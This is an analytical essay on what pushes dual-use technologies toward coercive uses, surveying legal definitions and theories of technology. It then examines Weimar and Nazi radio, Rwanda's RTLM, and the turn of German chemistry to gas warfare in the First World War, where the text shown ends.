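# What steered dual-use technologies toward or away from coercive uses

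## What dual use and coercive use mean, and how causes can be identified

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military ends or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. *Creative Uses of IT* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter) traces the concern to the 1950s, when governments had to manage both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which drew on the same science. Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, and computer scientists did later. Other examples include radio, industrial chemistry, cryptography (the science of keeping messages secret) and face recognition, each of which people have used for protection, trade or convenience and also to control, extort or kill.

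Any explanation of what caused one kind of use to prevail over another depends on what counts as dual use. Lawmakers have not settled on a single definition.

### Two senses of dual use

Export law mostly uses "dual use" in its civil–military sense. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which governs exports from the Union, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes, including software, and adds anything that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the US export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013) pairs civil applications with those related to the military, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, which Congress enacted in 2018, also lists "law-enforcement-related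 applications".

That extra phrase changes how police uses are classified. Suppose a city's police buy software to identify people who attended a protest, and a bank buys the same software to check its customers' identities. Neither use is military, so the European wording treats both as civil. The American statute separates the police use from the bank's, but it groups law enforcement with terrorism. Neither wording separates good uses from bad ones, since military equipment includes things like an army field hospital's radio.

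European legislators dealt with part of the gap by adding a category called "cyber-surveillance items", which covers dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. An exporter needs permission to sell even an unlisted item of this kind if the authorities have warned that the buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) limits the category to items designed mainly for covert surveillance. Ordinary cameras that film public spaces fall outside it, and face recognition falls inside it only in some circumstances. A general-purpose product that a police force uses for repression after the sale may therefore never have met the definition.

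Biologists and research funders tend to use the benefit–harm sense instead. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, described the dilemma as the potential for the same technologies to serve "human betterment" or bioterrorism. The summary of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, a comparative book on nuclear, biological and information technology, notes that this sense shifts attention from the item's characteristics to the context and the user. It also has the advantage of including repression by police.

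The benefit–harm sense of dual use is too broad, because nearly everything counts. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of a kitchen knife, which both cooks and murderers use, and propose a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as the test. In 2010 the philosopher John Forge offered a different limit, under which an item is dual-use if weapons are not its main purpose but there is enough risk that someone will make or improvise a weapon from it. As Riebe and colleagues note, Forge's definition excludes harmful technologies that are not weapons. A database of dissidents' faces would be one example. The benefit–harm sense also includes accidents, such as a laboratory leak, in which nobody coerces anyone.

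### Coercive use and drift

Coercive use means using a technology to compel, punish, track or silence people by force or the threat of it, in war, in domestic rule or in crime. Such use may or may not be lawful or justified. Police who identify a murder suspect from camera footage and then make an arrest have used the technology coercively, and most people would want them to. The Council of the European Union accepts that surveillance tools can be legitimate in police work if any restriction of rights has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than necessary. It places internal repression, which includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention, at the other extreme. Both are coercive uses, and defenders and critics of a police system often disagree about where it lies between them. A definition that counted only unlawful force would settle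 that disagreement in advance, usually in favour of the government that wrote the law.

Tracking is on the list because coercion tends to follow it. Monitoring journalists and activists can lead to intimidation, detention or killing, according to the same guidelines, and people who expect those consequences may fall silent before anyone arrests them. Counting phones to measure footfall in a shopping centre carries no such threat.

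Propaganda is the hardest case to classify. A broadcast that flatters a ruler may keep that ruler in power for decades, but it works by persuasion, and if all persuasion counted as coercion, every election advertisement would too. Propaganda therefore counts as coercive only when it recruits people to use force or incites them to do so. A station that asks listeners to join a militia, or tells them which neighbours to attack, meets this test. The drawback of this rule is that it excludes some repugnant propaganda.

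Drift means a lasting shift in what a technology is mainly used for, whether or not anyone planned it. A decade in which chemical firms worked mainly for armies would show that chemistry had drifted toward coercive use, but a single gas attack would not. Drift can also run the other way, from military to civilian use.

### Three accounts of what decides uses

One old explanation is that the technology itself determines whether it is used coercively. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, the historian Lewis Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies on human skill and is directed by the craftsman or farmer. It is weak but durable. Authoritarian technics is powerful, centralised and unstable. Mumford dated it to the first kings, who organised forced labourers into "human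 machines" and built on a scale no village could match, and he saw nuclear bombs, rockets and computers as its modern form. But his argument only partly supports this explanation, because he blamed the threat to democracy on a system of thought and organisation that had made control its chief purpose, not on any particular discovery or invention.

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, split the claim in two. The weaker claim is that a designer sometimes settles a political question through a choice that could have gone otherwise. Winner's example is about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with nine feet of clearance. By Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses ordered them built that way so that twelve-foot buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them, could not use the parkways to the beach. The stronger claim is that some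 technologies are inherently political. Winner distinguished technologies that *require* a certain arrangement of power to work from those that are only *strongly compatible* with one. Advocates of solar power thought it suited local democracy but did not think it needed democracy. Winner argued that the atom bomb does need a rigid, centralised chain of command, whoever governs the country that owns it.

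He also distinguished conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it, which limits what the bomb example can prove. A strict hierarchy around the warheads can coexist with an elected government outside the base, though democracies have to work to keep that hierarchy from spreading beyond it. The hierarchy also doesn't determine whom the government threatens. Winner offered his view as a complement to social explanations, not a replacement for them.

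The second account is social. Scholars of the social shaping of technology, many of whom call themselves social constructivists, study the institutions and interests around a device, including who paid for it, who could veto it and which rival designs lost. They argue that early developers seldom know what they are building towards, and that the bicycle did not have to end up looking as it does. One of Winner's own examples supports them. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II put moulding machines into his Chicago reaper works at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the firm abandoned them after three years, but by then they had helped McCormick destroy the moulders' union. His quarrel with his workers can explain the purchase in a way that efficiency cannot. Winner objects that the social account, taken literally, makes the hardware irrelevant,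 as if a weapon needed no more special explanation than a change in welfare policy.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to lead frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks both camps have missed the main pressure, which is military and economic competition. He made the argument in academic work on technological determinism in 2015 and again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must copy that group or lose resources to it, so a use that hardly anyone wanted can spread. Dafoe grants that constructivists are often right about the details of particular inventions,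 but he objects that their methods, built for close study of people and decisions, cannot explain patterns across whole civilisations.

The idea that rivalry speeds adoption has some support. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries take up new technology to avoid being open to attack or coercion by others. Nineteenth-century East Asia fits this idea less well. China and Japan both faced a growing threat from the Western powers, and Koyama et al. (2018) describe how Japan responded with a programme of state building and modernisation while China's response was more limited. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, start from the same contrast, which is hard to explain if threatened states are expected to respond in kind. Dafoe's argument can accommodate the contrast because it allows for groups that fail to adapt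 and later suffer for it, but this makes it a claim about the long run. Over the twenty or thirty years in which a government decides what to do with a technology, competition may constrain its choice only loosely.

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when very different governments acquire the same technology, such as face recognition. If the technology's properties determine how it is used, an elected government and a one-party state should end up using it in much the same way, whatever their laws. If institutions determine its use, the uses should diverge, and they should change again when the laws or the buyers change. If competition determines its use, rivals should converge on uses that give them an edge over each other, such as finding targets, and those that lag behind should suffer. The competition account predicts much less about uses that give no such edge.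 A state gains little against a foreign rival by tracking its own dissidents, unless its leaders believe that quiet at home is a strategic asset. Some leaders do believe this, so the exception is significant.

### How to isolate a cause

To choose between the accounts, a researcher can compare cases in which the technology is the same but one other thing differs. If the uses change while the equipment stays the same, the equipment alone cannot explain the change. For example, one could check whether the content of broadcasts changes when a transmitter passes from one government to another, whether shopkeepers and police who buy the same cameras from one firm influence its later products differently, or whether arrests differ between two cities after one of them bans a police tool.

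*Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) compares the effects of gunpowder weapons in Europe and Japan as a "virtual historical experiment." Guns developed over several centuries in Europe, whereas Japan received already developed arquebuses and cannon in 1543. Morillo concluded that stronger government, more than the guns, drove the military revolutions in both places. But Europe and Japan differed in far more than when guns arrived, and any of those other differences might have affected the outcomes.

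A simple comparison can also mistake a result for a cause. A city council may ban a police tool because its police hardly use it, and a government may buy surveillance equipment because it already expects unrest.

A natural experiment avoids some of these problems. In a natural experiment, chance or outside events, rather than researchers, expose some people or places to a cause and spare others. Suppose a hill blocks a radio signal, so that one village hears a station and a similar village behind the hill does not. If violence then rises in the village with reception, the broadcasts are a plausible cause, because the hill determined who could listen, rather than the villages' politics. The inference holds only if the hill does not affect violence in some other way, such as by keeping out roads and soldiers, and researchers spend much of their effort checking for that.

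Even a clean natural experiment may answer a different question from the one a historian is asking. Differences in radio reception caused by a hill can show how the broadcasts affected listeners, but not why people who wanted violence controlled the station. Answering that second question would require chance differences in who controlled the technology, who its customers were or what the law was, and such differences are rare.

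A deeper weakness of historical surveys is that authors choose cases because they are notorious. Suppose that 180 of 200 technologies had military funding and 20 did not, and that one in ten of each group drifted towards coercive use. That gives 18 funded cases and 2 unfunded ones. A historian who studied only the 20 that drifted would find that 90 per cent had military funding and would probably blame it, although funding made no difference in this example. To discover that, the historian would also need to study the 180 technologies that did not drift. Notorious cases also attract legends. Dafoe, for example, calls the story of Moses and the bridges an allegation.

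Cases of restraint help identify causes because they show whether a supposed cause was also present when a technology did not drift toward coercive use. Comparing a single case before and after a war or a court ruling also helps. But a handful of famous technologies is not a representative sample, so no one can calculate from them how often such drift happens.

### Four cases

A radio transmitter lets one speaker reach everyone within range who has a receiver, and whoever controls the transmitter decides who speaks. Broadcasters have used it for news, music and storm warnings, and some have used it to incite violence.

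Chemical firms built their plants to make dyes, bleach and fertiliser, and in the First World War governments used the same plants and chemists to make explosives and poison gas. A later treaty banned chemical weapons but let the industry continue. This raises the questions of how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the civilian economy each rely on the technology.

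After the Second World War, the United States restricted trade in encryption because its uses were mostly military. Civilian demand grew with the web. Riebe and colleagues describe how developers and civil-rights activists fought the government's plans to keep copies of decryption keys for the police.

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces, to unlock a phone or to find one person in a crowd. Chinese authorities have bought it on a large scale for policing, while some lawmakers in democracies have banned or limited police use of it.

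## Radio: who controlled the transmitters

Broadcasting needs few transmitters and many receivers. In the 1920s a receiver fitted on a kitchen shelf, but a transmitter was expensive and stood on a fixed site under a tall mast, so the authorities knew where it was. Two nearby stations on the same frequency also drowned each other out, so someone had to decide who could use which frequency. Broadcasting therefore has a chokepoint, a place in a technology's supply or operation where few actors can permit or block its use. German officials had to watch a few dozen masts at most to control radio, compared with a great many printing works to control the press.

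Governments could make frequencies scarcer than physics required. *The Savior of the Nation?*, Tworek's comparison of American, British and German radio, cites research in its notes on Portugal, whose government created an artificial shortage of frequencies in the 1930s and 1940s for its own political advantage. Interference meant that somebody would allocate frequencies, but it did not determine who or on what terms.

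### Three arrangements of the 1920s

The United States licensed private stations, most of them commercial. Until 1926 the Secretary of Commerce managed the airwaves under a 1912 law written mainly for ships' wireless. A federal court then ruled that the law did not let him hold stations to particular frequencies and hours, and within months some two hundred new stations were on the air, many of them interfering with older ones. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to grant licences of up to three years to stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The act barred the commission from censoring programmes, and a station that gave time to one candidate for office had to offer rivals the same opportunity. But the commission could still punish speech by refusing to renew a licence. In 1931 it closed the station of Robert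 Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher who used it to attack Catholics, Jews and local officials, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The act also let the president close or take over stations in a war or national emergency.

Britain chose to make broadcasting a monopoly. Wireless manufacturers formed the British Broadcasting Company in 1922 under a Post Office licence, and listeners paid for it through an annual fee. In 1927 it became a public corporation under a royal charter, with governors appointed on the government's advice. Ministers could forbid particular broadcasts and take over the transmitters in an emergency, but they did not run the programmes. They came close to taking over the transmitters during the General Strike of 1926, when Winston Churchill wanted to commandeer the company. The cabinet left it alone, and the BBC in turn kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the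 air after the government objected.

Germany's system looked more decentralised than Britain's. The state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924, and each at first decided its own programmes (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015, *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*). From 1925, however, the Postal Ministry held a majority of votes in the umbrella company above them, according to the introduction to Fischer's *Government Guidelines for Radio Broadcasters (July 1932)*. The private investors kept their shares but could be outvoted by the state.

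All three governments could take over the transmitters as a last resort. They differed in how many owners they would have to overrule and which laws they would have to break or change.

### How German radio became an arm of the state

Hans Bredow, the official who designed Germany's radio rules, hoped that educational and entertainment programs would unite the country after its defeat in the First World War. *A Lesson From 1930s Germany* (Tworek 2019) explains that he feared political broadcasts would inflame an already tense country. A single news agency, Dradag, soon produced all the political news for the regional radio companies. During the May 1924 election campaign, when Germany had only about 16,000 radio subscribers, Dradag gave five parties fifteen minutes of airtime each. The interior minister, Karl Jarres, then warned that uncontrolled political broadcasts could sway the masses.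 The state took a majority stake in Dradag and required its editors to report in line with official positions. By the December election, Germany had more than 460,000 registered listeners, and candidates got no airtime. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and stations broadcast almost none for about three years.

The government abandoned this neutrality in 1929. The Nazis and other right-wing parties had organised a referendum to repudiate Germany's war reparations, and ministers used the radio to campaign against it. Stations later carried political news and speeches that favoured the government. In the 1930 election campaign, every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. In the presidential election of spring 1932, Hitler was the main challenger, but only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could speak on the radio.

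Franz von Papen, a conservative whom Hindenburg made chancellor in June 1932, inherited and extended these controls. Under his government's guidelines of July 1932, which Fischer reproduces, stations were to adhere to Christian belief, cultivate "the Idea of the Reich", strengthen the listener's political thinking and will, and exclude anything that endangered German custom and culture. In November Papen centralised and nationalised the regional companies. "Radio commissioners" now monitored the content of all broadcasts, and the government had a daily slot for its own messages.

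Tworek presents the reforms of 1926 and 1932 as attempts to protect democracy that went wrong. That fits Bredow, who believed that more state direction would keep the republic from failing, better than it fits Papen. The seven guidelines mention neither democracy nor the republic, and Papen's cabinet governed partly by presidential decree. Papen was also seeking closer ties with the Nazis in the summer of 1932. During the July campaign they spoke on the radio three times, and government representatives spoke sixteen times. By the November campaign he had given up on closer ties. He spoke nine times and other members of the government eight, while the Nazis did not speak at all.

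Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Bredow resigned the next day, and the Nazis later imprisoned him. Between 1 February and the election of 5 March, Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times, having never had access to it before. Nazi officials, including Hitler, made 28 appearances in those five weeks, compared with four in the previous ten years. The new government shut out every other party except its coalition partner, the German National People's Party (DNVP), which made 12 appearances. The Nazis did not completely control radio until that autumn. But the state already owned the companies and had commissioners in place, so the new ministers could fill the schedule within days.

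### What radio did to the Nazi vote

To find out whether the broadcasts changed votes, Adena and colleagues first had to estimate who could hear them. They entered the location, frequency and power of every German transmitter into the Irregular Terrain Model, a program that predicts how a radio signal weakens with distance and obstacles. This gave them the signal strength at the centre of each of about 958 districts for every parliamentary election from 1928 to 1933. They then compared signal strength with the share of households that paid the monthly radio subscription, and found an S-shaped relationship. A slightly stronger signal made little difference where reception was still too poor to listen to or already clear, but it brought more subscribers in between. They used this curve to predict subscription rates from signal strength.

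Their main model has this form:

Nazi vote share = β × slant × exposure + district effect + election effect + controls

Exposure is the signal strength or the predicted subscription rate. Slant is 0 in 1928, when radio was apolitical, −1 from 1929 to 1932, when it favoured the government, and +1 in 1933, when it favoured the Nazis. The district effect accounts for whatever stayed constant about a place, and the election effect accounts for national swings. A positive β means that radio moved votes towards whoever controlled it. The coding is crude, since it treats Papen's radio of 1932 the same as the democratic coalition's radio of 1929, but the researchers could not measure the strength of the slant from the available records.

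Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to separate listeners from non-listeners, so the comparison also relies on distance from the transmitters. Engineers had placed these to reach as many people as possible, which made well-covered districts more urban than the rest. Adena and colleagues controlled for population, distance to the nearest large city, religion, occupation, unemployment, votes in 1924 and other factors. Two further checks are more persuasive. In the 1928 election, before the broadcasts became political, signal strength was not significantly related to the Nazi vote. And when the researchers held the coverage map fixed at a single date, so that only the content changed, the estimated effect still switched from negative in 1930 to positive in 1933. Districts where the Nazis had lagged may have had more voters left to win in 1933, which would produce a similar switch. The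 checks make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

In September 1930, the Nazi vote grew by 1.8 percentage points less in districts where the predicted radio subscription rate was 8.2 points higher (one standard deviation of the actual rate). In March 1933, the same difference was associated with about one percentage point more growth.

To work out the national effect in 1930, the researchers multiplied the estimated effect, 0.217, by the average predicted subscription rate, 18.76 per cent, which gives 4.1 percentage points. Without radio, the Nazis would have won an estimated 22.3 per cent of the vote instead of 18.2, close to the Social Democrats' 24.5. They had won 2.6 per cent in 1928, so radio reduced their gain by about a fifth.

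The same calculation for March 1933 gives 2.9 points, so the party would have won 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9 without five weeks of Nazi radio. Its share had risen by 10.8 points from 33.1 per cent in November 1932, and radio accounts for about 27 per cent of that gain. The remaining 7.9 points had other causes. During the campaign, the government arrested Communist leaders and Nazis violently attacked Social Democratic meetings.

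Adena and colleagues describe 41.0 per cent as the share the Nazis would have won if someone had switched the radio off in January. But their comparison starts from November, when districts with good coverage were still hearing Papen campaign against Hitler. The 2.9-point difference therefore estimates the combined effect of ending anti-Nazi broadcasts and starting pro-Nazi ones. It may have mattered, because the DNVP's share of about 8 per cent gave the coalition only a bare majority of votes. With the Nazis at 41.0 per cent, the coalition would have fallen just short unless the missing votes had gone to the DNVP.

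Weimar radio appears to have been more persuasive than Nazi radio. Assuming each radio subscription reached four voters, the 1930 broadcasts persuaded 36.8 per cent of persuadable listeners not to vote for extremists, while the 1933 broadcasts persuaded 9.8 per cent to vote for the Nazis. The comparison overstates Weimar radio's advantage, because putting someone off a party is easier than winning a vote for it, and a discouraged voter can stay at home. The Nazi campaign was also shorter and targeted poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

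Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor after an election in which the Nazis had no airtime and their vote fell from 37.3 to 33.1 per cent, so Nazi broadcasts did not put him in office. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, boasted in August 1933 that the Nazis owed their rise to the radio and the aeroplane. Tworek argues that Hitler's flights from rally to rally did help the party win power, but that radio helped it keep power afterwards.

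### Denunciations, deportations and backfire

Election broadcasts only persuade, but broadcasts that encourage people to denounce their neighbours to the secret police incite the use of force.

Adena and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing radio signal strength in German cities in 1937 with two main outcomes. The first was the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942. Deportations in those years depended heavily on denunciations by local people, whereas later ones were systematic and are a poor measure of local attitudes. The second was the number of antisemitic letters that residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21 per cent more deportations (the average was 11.7 people per city) and 22 per cent more letters. Radio had no significant effect on attacks on synagogues in the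 pogrom of November 1938, perhaps because party officials organised those attacks and ordinary residents played a small part.

These results are less reliable than the election results. The researchers compared different cities at one time and could not follow the same city as the radio content changed, so unmeasured differences between cities could bias the results more.

The effect of Nazi radio also varied sharply with a city's medieval history. In cities that had seen pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–50, where earlier research had found that antisemitism persisted, the effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities where a medieval Jewish community had escaped a pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28 per cent *fewer* deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the claims were false learned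 from them how dangerous the regime was, and that some may have become readier to hide Jews, though they have no direct evidence of what these listeners thought. Still, the reversal is evidence against the idea that the broadcasts worked only by signalling that persecution would go unpunished, since that message should not have reduced denunciations anywhere.

A pogrom six centuries earlier is only a rough measure of listeners' opinions. A more recent measure, the 1924 vote for a far-right antisemitic party, partly supports the finding. Radio again had a larger effect where that party had done well, but where it had done badly the effect was typically close to zero rather than negative. It is safer to conclude that Nazi radio had little effect on unsympathetic listeners than that it regularly turned them against the regime.

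### Rwanda's RTLM and the dispute over its effects

In April 1994 someone shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government, and over the next hundred days soldiers, militias and civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) had been on the air since July 1993. Its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and sometimes named people and places that killers then attacked. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders of instigating genocide.

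Rwanda is hillier than much of Germany, and *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) used its hills to estimate how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. The study predicted what share of each village could receive RTLM, using the positions of the station's two transmitters and a detailed terrain map, and compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district. It accounted for each village's altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception came largely from whether a hilltop blocked the signal. It measured violence by the number of people local courts prosecuted for genocide crimes: about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for killings and attacks by ordinary civilians.

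Prosecutions were about 62 to 69 per cent higher in a village with full reception than in one with none. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the national effect was much smaller. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, whether or not they could receive RTLM themselves. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 9.9 per cent of the total. The share was 29 per cent for militia violence and 6.5 per cent for civilian violence. In the model, about 16,000 of the roughly 22,000 extra militia members resulted from the influence of neighbouring villages and 6,000 from reception in their own.

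Prosecutions are an imperfect record of who took part. For example, radio reception could have raised prosecutions without raising violence if it made witnesses bolder after the war. Yanagizawa-Drott checked for this using the state station, Radio Rwanda, which was less extreme during the genocide and became the new government's main outlet afterwards. Reception of Radio Rwanda had no significant effect on prosecutions. This makes it more likely that RTLM's content, rather than access to radio in general, did the harm.

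The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier challenged the popular belief that RTLM drove the genocide in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version, sets out his evidence on exposure and timing. RTLM probably did not reach the whole country, though the killing took place throughout it. Straus drew up four possible maps of the station's coverage, and none matched the dates on which violence began in different regions. Most of the killing happened before early May, but most of the inflammatory broadcasts that the tribunal cited aired on 13 May or later.

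Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in fifteen prisons. None named radio as the main reason for taking part, though about 15 per cent said yes when asked directly whether it had led them to join the attacks. Most said that local officials, or groups of violent men who went from house to house, had recruited them face to face.

Only four of the surviving dated transcripts come from the weeks when most of the killing took place, so nobody knows how extreme a typical broadcast was then. The reach of the broadcasts is also uncertain. Straus relied on trial testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used data from Rwanda's broadcasting agency, which listed the Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the agency was right, some of Straus's maps understate the area the broadcasts covered.

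The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. An estimate of 10 per cent leaves 90 per cent of participation to other causes, and Straus accepts that radio "catalyzed" some hardliners and had a "marginal but real" impact. The spillovers may explain why so few prisoners blamed radio. A man recruited in person by a militia leader from the next village would name the leader, even if the leader had acted on a broadcast. Straus's evidence is better for judging how important radio was relative to other causes of the genocide, but whether the station added to the violence at all is easier to judge from the comparison of neighbouring villages.

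Danning (2018) criticizes that comparison in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, which argues that reception is a poor proxy for listening. Adena and colleagues could check their signal estimates against subscriptions, but nobody has equivalent figures for Rwandan villages. People in the region often listened in groups, carried radios to work and farmed on slopes where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also cites work by Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing.

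The objection about listening is sound but weaker than Danning suggests. If people heard RTLM regardless of whether their own village had reception, villages with and without reception should have had similar levels of violence. Random error of this kind usually hides an effect or makes it look smaller. The error could create a false effect only if it were correlated with some other cause of violence. Danning suggests this could have happened because terrain may have influenced both the predicted signal and where families chose to live, but does not show that it did.

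Danning also removed radio reception from the model and found that its predictions hardly changed. Danning reported this in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary written for the free-speech group FIRE, Danning's employer at the time. The test is weaker than it sounds, because a model that already includes each village's commune, terrain and population may gain little accuracy from one more factor, even if that factor caused a tenth of the violence. The evidence that radio had an effect therefore looks stronger than the evidence for the effect's size, and 51,000 is best read as a rough estimate.

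### Does protective control pass to the next government?

Tworek draws on the German case to warn that a later government can use state control over content for other purposes. The events of early 1933 support this. Officials had spent nine years bringing radio news, ownership and supervision under the state, partly to keep extremists off the air, and the Nazis then took over the whole system at once.

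Adena and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same country, arguing that restrictions on extremist speech help the media protect a young democracy. Their estimate for 1930 supports this. Giving the Nazis equal airtime that year would have removed a barrier that apparently lowered their vote share by about four points, when delaying their rise could still have helped the republic.

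Adena and colleagues found that radio held back the Nazi vote in September 1930, when the regional companies still had private shareholders and no commissioners monitored their output. That effect did not depend on nationalisation, the final and most dangerous step, which Papen took more than two years later. Weimar's experience is therefore a stronger argument against giving ministers direct control of schedules than against every rule about who may broadcast.

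Dispersed ownership of radio would probably have given only limited protection. No Weimar government had built a central authority over the press, yet by the summer of 1933 the Nazis had closed every independent newspaper. Private owners did not reliably defend the republic either. Alfred Hugenberg, an industrialist who led the DNVP, owned newspapers, a film company and a news agency that supplied much of the provincial press, and he required the agency's editors to campaign for a nationalist programme. In January 1933 he joined Hitler's cabinet. Central control of radio mainly gave the Nazis speed, which was valuable because an election was five weeks away.

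The British and American cases cannot show whether the BBC's charter or the American ban on censorship would have slowed down a government like the Nazis'. The BBC was more centralised than German radio had been before 1932, and ministers held emergency powers over it, but no such movement came to power in Britain.

RTLM complicates the lesson further because it was nominally private. Straus calls it "semi-private", and Danning notes that it shared many staff and much equipment with Radio Rwanda. One of its founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, had directed the agency that regulated the media, and President Habyarimana was among its strongest backers. The hardliners had their own station nine months before they seized the state, so they did not need to capture a public one. Radio Rwanda was largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide because of management struggles. A rule that kept ministers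 out of broadcasting would not have stopped RTLM; that would have taken a regulator willing and able to act against the president's allies.

Outsiders could also have acted against RTLM, which depended on two transmitters. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked the international community to jam its signals. Opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech, and the US Department of Defense estimated it would cost about $4 million. State Department officials decided against jamming, and RTLM kept broadcasting until Tutsi-led rebels took power in mid-July.

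## Chemistry and war: how a civilian industry was turned to weapons

Private companies owned Germany's chemical works in 1914, and the army had no plan for turning their ordinary products into weapons. The General Staff expected to defeat France within weeks and had prepared the economy for a short war, as the historian Florian Schmaltz told Nachrichten aus der Chemie (2015), a German chemists' magazine. On 22 April 1915, less than nine months into the war, German troops released chlorine gas against French and British lines near Ypres in Belgium. The Nazis could take over German radio in weeks because earlier ministers had centralised it. Nobody had centralised the chemical industry before the war, so officers, firms and scientists had to build ties with one another during it.

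### From dyes to chlorine

About half a dozen German firms, grouped in two alliances, made nearly 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes. The largest of them together employed about a thousand chemists, who invented and tested new dyes and drugs. Several of the industry's everyday materials were poisonous, including chlorine, which towns used to disinfect water, and phosgene, a gas that dye makers used as an intermediate. BASF, one of these firms, writes in its own history, *Toxic Gas Production During World War I*, that every chemical company had chlorine available. None of these companies had developed the products for military use.

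When the Prussian War Ministry asked the leading dye companies to make explosives in August 1914, they refused because their plants lacked the safeguards that insurers required. They agreed only to supply nitrates, much as they had before the war. The war then left them with idle plants and staff, because Germany had banned dye exports at its outbreak and the British blockade cut the firms off from most of their foreign customers. The blockade also stopped shipments of Chilean saltpetre, the nitrate that Germany needed for both fertiliser and explosives, and the army began to fear that it would run out of munitions.

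In September 1914 Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, set up a committee of officers, scientists and industrialists to look for chemicals that might serve as weapons. Its members included the physical chemist Walther Nernst and Carl Duisberg of the dye firm Bayer. They started with irritants, which they thought the existing treaties allowed. The army tried these on both fronts with little or no effect. By the end of the year the western armies had dug trenches and neither side could break through, and Falkenhayn asked for something lethal.

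Fritz Haber then proposed chlorine. He directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry in Berlin and had volunteered as an adviser to the War Ministry when the war began. Accounts differ on whose idea the attack was. Schmaltz credits Nernst with first suggesting chemical weapons and Haber with first suggesting chlorine. Susanne Kiewitz writes in *Haber, Fritz* (2017), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that Falkenhayn approached Haber and proposed releasing the gas from canisters. The two versions may be compatible, since Haber would have preferred artillery shells and gave way because the army was short of them.

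Haber's main contribution was to connect people who seldom dealt with one another. He had worked with BASF for years, he ran a research institute, and he learned quickly what the generals wanted. In April 1918 he compared the pre-war arrangement to a house in which the general lived on the best floor and greeted the scholar politely, but relied on the industrialist, who also lived there, to pass messages between them. Haber took on the role of messenger himself. He persuaded the army to form special gas units and recruited scientists for them, including the future Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, James Franck and Gustav Hertz. Max Born, another future laureate, refused to join.

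Most senior officers disliked the idea of gas, and Falkenhayn himself doubted it would work. The plan went ahead at Ypres partly because Berthold von Deimling, a general in charge there, supported it. He later wrote that war is "self-defense that knows no rules".

The attack reportedly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured about 5,000. The defenders panicked and left a gap in their line, but the German high command had too few reserves ready to exploit it. The Kaiser still promoted Haber to captain, and by February 1916 Haber's institute was working almost exclusively for the military, which paid its costs. The institute had about 2,000 staff by the end of the war.

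### Why the Hague declaration did not stop it

Germany had seemingly ruled this out in 1899, when it and other states signed a declaration on gas at the Hague peace conference. The text, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, commits them not to use projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars between the signatories, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined either side.

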